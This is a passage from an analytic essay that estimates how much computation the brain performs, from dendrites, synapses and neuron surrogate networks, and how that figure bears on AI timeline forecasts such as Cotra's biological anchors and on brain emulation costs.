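It also depends on the tree structure. If each of ten subunits could receive all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would rise to 10,000. Artificial networks usually have such overlapping connections, which is one reason a network that imitates a neuron can need far more arithmetic than a tree with the same inputs. The tree is not a perfect description, because spikes that travel back into the dendrites let distant branches influence one another, but all such influence has to pass along the same few branches.

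### Why counting by events and counting by the clock differ

The elevenfold limit comes from comparing two neurons that process every input at every time-step, but the baseline formula counts an input only when a spike arrives.

The two methods give very different results for the toy neuron. If each of its 1,000 inputs fires once per second, they deliver an average of one spike per millisecond. The table shows the FLOPs needed per millisecond if the program applies all the nonlinear rules at every step.

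| Neuron | Every input counted at every step | Inputs counted only when they spike |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 subunits | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 subunits | 2,110 | 1,111 |
| A rule at every junction | About 11,000 | About 11,000 |

A hundred subunits roughly double the total in the middle column and multiply it by 101 in the last. Compared with an estimate that counts one FLOP per event and nothing for the cell body, they multiply the total by about 1,100. The tree argument is sound, but it limits the increase to elevenfold only if the starting estimate already includes computation for every synapse at every step. For 10¹¹ neurons, that starting estimate would be about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s before adding dendrites.

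Event-driven counting could also reduce the compute needed for dendrites, if a program updated each subunit only when it received a spike. Each update would take 12 FLOPs to calculate how far the branch's voltage had decayed since its last input, 2 to update the voltage, 10 to apply the rule, and 3 to pass the change to the cell body and check the threshold. At 27 FLOPs per event, the whole brain would need 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 times less than with updates every millisecond.

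This saving may not be fully available, because an input can have effects after it arrives. An NMDA spike, for example, keeps developing after the last input that helped to start it. If a program had to simulate a subunit every millisecond for 50 ms after each input, a subunit with ten inputs at one spike per second each would need simulating 39 per cent of the time. The estimate would then fall only from 1.1 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁶. At 0.1 spikes per second, the subunit would need simulating 5 per cent of the time, and the estimate would be about 5 × 10¹⁵. A program could save more by treating branches as linear until enough inputs coincide, since weak inputs add almost linearly in the tissue experiments.

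Similar reductions in compute may be possible at the cell body. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many time-steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period together. Sarpeshkar seems to make a stronger assumption, counting 1,200 FLOPs for the ion channels of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron only when the neuron fires. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons would then need 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if the same model ran continuously.

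The length of the time-step matters as much as the number of subunits. With 100 subunits, updating every 10 ms would take 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and every 0.1 ms, 1.1 × 10¹⁸. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist whose simulated networks recognise written numbers and continue sequences of them, typically uses steps of 1 ms. But with standard numerical methods, some simulations of simple neurons need steps of 0.001 ms to reproduce how a network synchronises. Neurons in the owl's hearing system also respond to timing differences of less than 0.01 ms. Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare enough to leave the total almost unchanged.

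An electrical synapse has no events to count, because current flows directly from one cell to the other through channels that join them, whether or not either cell fires. Eliasmith suggests modelling it as a connection that updates at every time-step. One electrical synapse would then take as much computation as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Electrical synapses are much less common than chemical ones, but they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer for their total computation to stay below the baseline.

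Event-driven counting also assumes hardware that can skip inactive connections. According to the chip company Cerebras, hardware that cannot skip zeros wastes 50 to 98 per cent of the multiplications in deep learning. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem and not a sign that the brain's tasks need more computation. That is reasonable for an estimate of arithmetic, but a real machine may need a higher FLOP/s rating than the estimate.

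### Imitating every neuron with a network

The highest estimate from experiments on simulated neurons uses the seven-layer network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to copy a rat pyramidal cell. Carlsmith used the layer sizes to estimate how much arithmetic the network performs, and the study's lead author thought the result looked about right. Each layer has 128 channels and reads 35 ms of the previous layer's output.

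| Part of the network | Calculation | Multiply-adds per ms |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 | 5.7 million |
| Other six layers | 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 | 3.4 million |
| **Total** | | **About 10 million** |

A multiply-add is two FLOPs, so one cell needs 2 × 10⁷ FLOPs per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Skipping inputs that carry no spike would remove most of the first layer's computation. The other six layers need 6.9 million FLOPs per millisecond, so the whole-brain estimate would be about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

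Carlsmith also gave a very loose figure of 10²⁴ FLOP/s for running the detailed simulation, based on how much faster the network ran than the simulation. Counting the simulation's compartments directly gives 8 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is less than the full network needs.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has about 69 billion neurons, some 80 per cent of the brain's total. Most are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses, and the whole cerebellum makes up only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. The cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. Using the surrogate only for those gives

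1.6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The other neurons could be simulated with a simple spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns and takes 13 FLOPs to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. Running it for 84 billion neurons would add only 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Some cells outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, have very elaborate dendrites and might need more compute. However, many neurons in the cortex are smaller than the layer 5 cell that the surrogate imitates, so they might need less.

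The compute estimate depends much more on the network used to model each neuron than on the number of neurons. Spieler and colleagues report that their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron predicts the cell better than earlier networks with the same number of parameters or the same amount of compute. At two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond, their standard version, with 53,000 parameters, would need 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the cortex. The smallest version, at 4,810 FLOPs per millisecond, would need 4.8 × 10¹⁷ and 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, respectively.

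The figure of 2 × 10²¹ therefore reflects the convolutional network's inefficiency more than the neuron's complexity. Even the smallest ELM may use much more compute than the minimum needed to model the neuron.

None of these surrogates learns the way the simulated cell's synapses would. Adding gradient descent, using Carlsmith's factor of two, would raise the cortex estimate based on the smallest ELM to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

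### Doing a neuron's task without the neuron

A program may not need to simulate a neuron if it can compute the same function another way. For example, the simulated pyramidal cell in *What can a neuron compute* learned 10-bit parity (whether an odd number of ten inputs are active), which a small network of point neurons can also compute.

The network has ten hidden units, each connected to all ten inputs. The first turns on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three inputs are active, the first three hidden units turn on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of active inputs is odd. If four are active, the sum is 0, which means the number is even.

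This network has 110 weights and 11 threshold rules. At two FLOPs per weight and one per rule, each output takes 231 FLOPs. If a neuron produced ten outputs per second, 10¹¹ of these networks would need 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, only about twice the baseline. Imitating the cell for the tenth of a second between outputs takes 481,000 FLOPs with the smallest ELM and two billion with the convolutional network.

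Parity is only one task, and a real neuron may perform several tasks, or none that can be described simply. The comparison shows how large the gap can be between the compute needed to simulate a neuron and the compute needed to perform its task, but nobody can apply it across the brain without knowing what each neuron does.

One way to estimate the brain's compute is to scale up from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as well as the retina does takes about 10⁹ calculations per second. Carlsmith roughly calculates that two artificial networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if enlarged to cover the whole retina. Scaled up to the whole brain, Moravec's estimate gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, depending on the scaling method. Moravec left out much of what the retina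 does, such as adapting to changes in light, which explains part of the gap. Carlsmith doubts that the missing functions account for a factor of 10,000 or more.

Counting a chip's components can greatly overestimate its computing power. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip actually performs. Counting synapses or subunits could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way, although nobody knows which of the brain's parts corresponds to a transistor.

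Other methods avoid counting the brain's operations. An image classifier that roughly matches people at naming objects in photographs uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per image. Carlsmith treated such a classifier as equivalent to a small part of the visual cortex, allowed for its weaknesses and scaled up, which gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he admits that he guessed the larger corrections. AI Impacts counted the signals that pass between neurons and multiplied by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Neither method depends on what happens inside a dendrite, and both results mostly fall at or below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They are weak support for that range, because the first relies on guesses and the second assumes that brains balance arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do.

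### The cases side by side

The table below compares the cases with a baseline of one FLOP per synaptic event, at 10¹⁴ events per second. The event rate could be ten times higher or lower, and so could any total that depends on it.

| Assumption | Multiplier | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per event | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| A parity network for each neuron, run ten times per second | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
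| Point neurons, output rule applied every ms | 11 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 subunits per neuron, updated only at events | 27 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Depression and facilitation calculated at every synapse | 33 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Three compartments per neuron, updated every ms | 33 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sarpeshkar's allowance per event | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith's highest allowances for transmission and learning | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
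| Smallest ELM for each cortical neuron | 770 | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil's allowance per event | 1,000 | 10¹⁷ |
| 100 subunits per neuron, updated every ms | 1,100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Smallest ELM for every neuron | 4,800 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Slow learning variables at every synapse, updated every ms | 7,000 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| A nonlinear rule at every junction, applied every ms | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
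| Standard ELM for each cortical neuron | 17,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Standard ELM for every neuron | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional surrogate for each cortical neuron | 3.2 million | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Thagard's count of proteins | 10 million | 10²¹ |
| Convolutional surrogate for every neuron | 20 million | 2 × 10²¹ |

Only the convolutional surrogate and the protein count raise the baseline by a factor of a million or more. A much smaller network can replace the surrogate, and the protein count assumes faster operation than the chemistry seems to allow.

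Multipliers for synapses and dendrites should not be multiplied together, because a program does the synaptic and dendritic computations separately and their FLOPs add. With Carlsmith's highest allowances for synapses and 100 subunits in each neuron, the estimate is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for synapses plus 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for dendrites, or 1.3 × 10¹⁷ in total. Multiplying the baseline of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by both 200 and 1,100 would wrongly give 2.2 × 10¹⁹.

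Estimates between about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ differ mainly in how often they assume a program must update each branch. Estimates that give each neuron 100 subunits fall at both ends of this range. Measuring how often branches leave their linear range in a working brain would help narrow it, but further evidence that dendrites compute nonlinearly would do little.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts Carlsmith interviewed in 2020 were divided, though more of them favoured simple models. Anthony Zador thought that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Stephen Baccus recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel, a pioneer of dendrite research, that about five subunits per neuron would be enough. Updating five subunits every millisecond would take about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Blake Richards thought it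 reasonable to allow about one FLOP per event for transmission and ten times as much for learning.

Barak Pearlmutter expected the compute for deciding when neurons fire to be "in the noise", because the brain has far fewer neurons than synapses. That holds if a program makes those decisions about as often as spikes arrive. If it makes them every millisecond, even a ten-FLOP rule takes ten times as much compute as all the synaptic events in the baseline.

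Eric Jonas thought that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than adding up the inputs. Applying this to the baseline gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which covers most of the table. Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of the argument that treating dendrites as small tree-like networks keeps their compute manageable. Erik De Schutter said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist out of habit in the field.

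Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, preferred to plan for the most demanding estimates while the question remains open. Larson thinks no simulation reproduces even half of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system, although it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith replies that a shortage of compute does not seem to be the main obstacle. The simulations' failure is better evidence that researchers lack data about the worm's neurons than that those neurons perform many operations.

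The balance of expert opinion is weak evidence. Carlsmith's sample was not representative, and he suspects it favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Many of the experts acknowledged that views on this question can come from gut feeling, training or a wish for their own research to matter.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These estimates apply to any method of performing the tasks. Carlsmith also gives probabilities for the narrower case of a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

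| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

The median is slightly above 10¹⁵. Carlsmith calls the numbers rough and says they were still shifting in the last stages of the work.

Carlsmith gave a 25 per cent chance to needing more than 10¹⁷, although he saw little positive evidence for needing that much. One of his main reasons was the large amount of arithmetic in networks that imitate neurons, especially the convolutional surrogate. The ELM neuron, which appeared three years later, makes that example much weaker because it is a smaller network. On this point alone, the chance of needing more than 10¹⁷ should now be below 25 per cent, and the chance of needing more than 10²¹ should fall further. The reduction should be modest, because Carlsmith already suspected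 that a smaller network would work. His other reasons still stand, including the possibility that learning requires frequent updates at every synapse.

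## What a changed estimate does to AI forecasts

Early AI forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speed to find the year in which machines would match it. In 1988 Hans Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers of that speed, and human-level AI with them, by about 2010. Ray Kurzweil later used 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021) retells both forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to argue against the method. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

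If computers double in speed every year, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date in this kind of forecast by only about ten years, and a millionfold error by about twenty. The larger problem is that fast hardware still needs the right program, which modern AI systems acquire through training. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that the compute needed to train a system is related to the compute needed to run it, so a brain estimate can help predict when training will become feasible. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on that relationship.

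### From brain FLOP/s to training compute

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra starts from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and allows ten times as much for a machine, given the sophistication of AI designs in 2020.

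Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. Most networks use 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter for each input they process, and Cotra assumes that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP/s per parameter based on these ranges, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

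Larger networks need more training data. Cotra calculates the total as

training FLOPs = F × H × D.

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. H, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. D is the number of such stretches of experience, which grows with the number of parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10¹³ stretches, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOPs. Cotra considers horizons from one second to 32 years plausible and calls the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty.

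Three of Cotra's six "anchors" come from that calculation, one each for short, medium and long horizons. The weights below are from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The last column shows how the training requirement changes if the brain estimate rises tenfold.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOPs | Weight | Effect of a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
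| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain uses in growing up, plus an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% | About 10 times |
| Neural network (three horizons) | A brain-sized model with parameters in proportion | 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ | 65% in total | About 100 times |
| Genome | A brain-sized model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | About 10 times |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems used over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | None directly |

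The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Anchors that use the human brain figure therefore have 80 per cent of the weight.

The evolution anchor uses worms instead. Cotra multiplies 10²¹ animals by 10,000 FLOP/s each and by 10¹⁶ seconds. A nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so this allows little more than one FLOP/s per synapse. If worm synapses and branches also need more computation, the anchor rises in the same proportion.

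The neural network anchors are the most sensitive to the brain estimate because it affects their training compute in two ways. If the estimate is ten times higher, the model needs ten times as much compute to run and, because it has more parameters, roughly ten times as much training data, so training compute rises about a hundredfold. But the increase in data is doubtful if the higher estimate comes from dendrites. Complex dendrites raise the number of FLOPs per synapse without adding synapses, and learning in a neuron seems mainly to adjust the synapses. A model of such a brain could therefore do more arithmetic with the same number of parameters, and its training compute would then rise only tenfold. The hundredfold rise applies if the additional processing has its own adjustable parameters.

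Cotra then estimates when a developer could afford each total. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run can grow to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The result was a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

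### A lifetime of brain compute

The lifetime anchor is the simplest example of how much the brain estimate can matter. Cotra counts 32 years from birth to peak productivity, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would perform 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs in that time, but the total rises to 10³⁰ at 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is roughly the highest estimate from networks that imitate neurons.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was for the language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so some later runs were probably larger.

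| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOPs) | Compared with Grok 4's training | With Cotra's thousandfold allowance (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times smaller | 10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times smaller | 10²⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times larger | 10³³ |

Data centre capacity also shows how wide the range is. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a common estimate, that site could perform 10²⁴ FLOPs in ten minutes but would need more than 18 years for 10³⁰.

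Cotra added the thousandfold allowance because machines learn less from each example than people do. GPT-3, an early language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Evolution may also give babies useful expectations, such as a sense of what faces look like. Cotra still gave this anchor little weight because, if so little compute were enough, companies could already have afforded to train a transformative model in 2020, and none had done so. Cotra therefore ruled out totals below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOPs and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

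The allowance looks more reasonable now than it did then. A total of 10²⁷ FLOPs is only twice Grok 4's training compute, and AI systems already do expert work in mathematics. The same progress is evidence against the bottom row of the table. If human-level ability required 10³³ FLOPs, systems trained with about a millionth of that should still be far from solving problems that defeated generations of experts. Current systems may still turn out to be far from human level at other things, such as controlling a body or learning continuously.

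### Converting factors into years

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. If growth continues at a constant yearly factor g, a requirement that rises by a factor k arrives later by

log k / log g years.

For a tenfold rise and fivefold growth, that is 1/0.70, or 1.4 years.

| Yearly growth | Delay from 10 times more training compute | From a million times more | From a trillion times more |
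|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9-fold | 2.1 years | 12.9 years | 25.8 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 8.6 years | 17.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 7.7 years | 15.4 years |
| 10.7-fold, including better algorithms | 1.0 years | 5.8 years | 11.7 years |

Suppose dendrites raise the brain estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If available training compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast is delayed by 2.9 years if the training compute required rises in proportion to the brain estimate, and by 5.7 years if it rises with the square. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would delay the forecast by 8.6 or 17.2 years.

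These delays assume that developers are limited by compute rather than by data, money or ideas. They also assume steady growth, which is far from certain. Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold growth as a starting point, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from running each training job for longer, a trend that Epoch AI thinks could end around 2027. Without that third, fivefold growth would fall to the 2.9-fold in the table's first row, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

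Leading companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so its share can still grow, but not indefinitely. More capable models do not always come from larger training runs, either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text.

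### Whether machines need to spend compute as brains do

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's compute is almost no guide to an AI's, because the two use it differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw that much power. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another, and may need fewer steps in total. The compute an AI needs also depends on how much its designers know. Since knowledge accumulates, Yudkowsky expects estimates based on today's methods to be too high more often than too low.

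If Yudkowsky is right, discoveries about dendrites should barely change AI forecasts. He does not rule out hidden computation in the brain, though. He thinks the processes behind lasting changes in synapses could turn out to be computationally important, although he dismisses the idea that intelligence depends on every neurotransmitter molecule.

A partial reply is that Cotra's method estimates a late date for AI rather than the most likely one. Epoch AI's summary describes training a single huge model as an unusually brute-force route to AI, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound". This defence is fair, but it implies that cheaper routes may come first. It also makes a higher brain estimate less alarming, since a later upper bound does not by itself mean that AI will arrive later.

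Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, also uses the brain to set an upper limit, but a much lower one. Byrnes estimates that the brain's synapses carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second and considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. One RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform about that much. Byrnes reasons that a program need not copy neurons one by one. For instance, if the brain represents an item by a random set of active cells, a program could give the item a serial number instead.

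Critics reply that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, which uses nearly every number in a large table. One critic estimates that storing the brain's sparse connections as dense tables would require 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and that updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Memory also limits the card's speed. If each operation needs one byte from memory, 10¹⁴ operations per second need 10¹⁴ bytes per second, about 100 times what the card can deliver.

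These objections are strong against running a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain on a single card. They are weaker against Byrnes's claim, which is about any program with the same abilities. But that claim depends on someone finding such a program, and counting spikes cannot show that one exists. The critics are right that FLOP/s alone is a poor measure of a machine. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

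Complex neurons could also delay AI in a way that FLOP estimates don't measure. If evolution built useful algorithms into the shapes and channels of dendrites, researchers might need a long time to find equivalents, even if the algorithms take little compute to run. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which limits how much evolution could have encoded, but even a short algorithm can be hard to discover. The success of networks made from simple units suggests that many abilities don't depend on these algorithms. A delay is more plausible in learning from few examples, where people still seem to have an advantage.

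### What recent forecasts rest on

Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" when announcing them in *Draft report on AI timelines*. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median forecast from 2050 to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the forecast's record, Scott Alexander reports that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, based largely on a study of image classifiers, but the actual figure was about 3. Together with growth in compute, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than 2020's models used. That growth would take 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7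 years at the actual rate.

The choice of anchor mattered less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Alexander finds that keeping only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The brain figure still matters, because this is one of the anchors in which it counts twice. A millionfold higher figure would therefore add another twelve factors of ten, doubling the distance.

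At least one recent forecast still uses brain anchors. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that lets AI speed up its own development. John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. Much of the recent discussion relies instead on what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. By early 2026 models could complete tasks of several hours and were approaching a full day. The AI Futures team guesses that AI will start to improve itself seriously once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. A forecaster can extend METR's trend to that threshold without estimating the brain's FLOP/s, though the threshold is also a guess.

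Yudkowsky rejects Cotra's method, while Alexander thinks its structure held up well and one badly estimated input spoiled the result. A reviewer of her draft called it the best thing written on AI timelines and urged other forecasters to adapt the framework using their own estimates of the training requirement. The most durable part of the framework may therefore be its comparison of compute required with compute available, which can be made with or without a brain estimate.

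### Where the brain figure still matters

Brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software, depends on these estimates far more than AI forecasts do. An AI can reach the same ability by another method, but an emulation has to preserve the way that individual responds. Even Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in detail. If dendrites shape a person's memories or habits, an emulation must include them, even if a simpler program could pass the same tests.

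The estimate also affects how many human-level systems a given stock of chips could run, which Shiller needs to know to count digital minds. Anyone who knows an existing model's size and speed can calculate its compute directly. For emulations, or for abilities that no AI yet has, the brain remains one of the few guides to how much compute is needed. Epoch AI puts the computing power of the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its capital cost at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

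| FLOP/s per brain | H100s needed for arithmetic | Capital cost | Brains the data centre could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $50,000 | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $5 million | 7,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $50 billion | None |

The memory requirement changes the figures in the first two rows. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the lower estimate of 59 terabytes for the brain's synaptic strengths would fill about 740 chips, costing $37 million. An emulation that stored all its synaptic strengths in the chips' own memory would need that many chips whether the brain performs 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dendrites would add to its hardware cost only if they raised the compute requirement above about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
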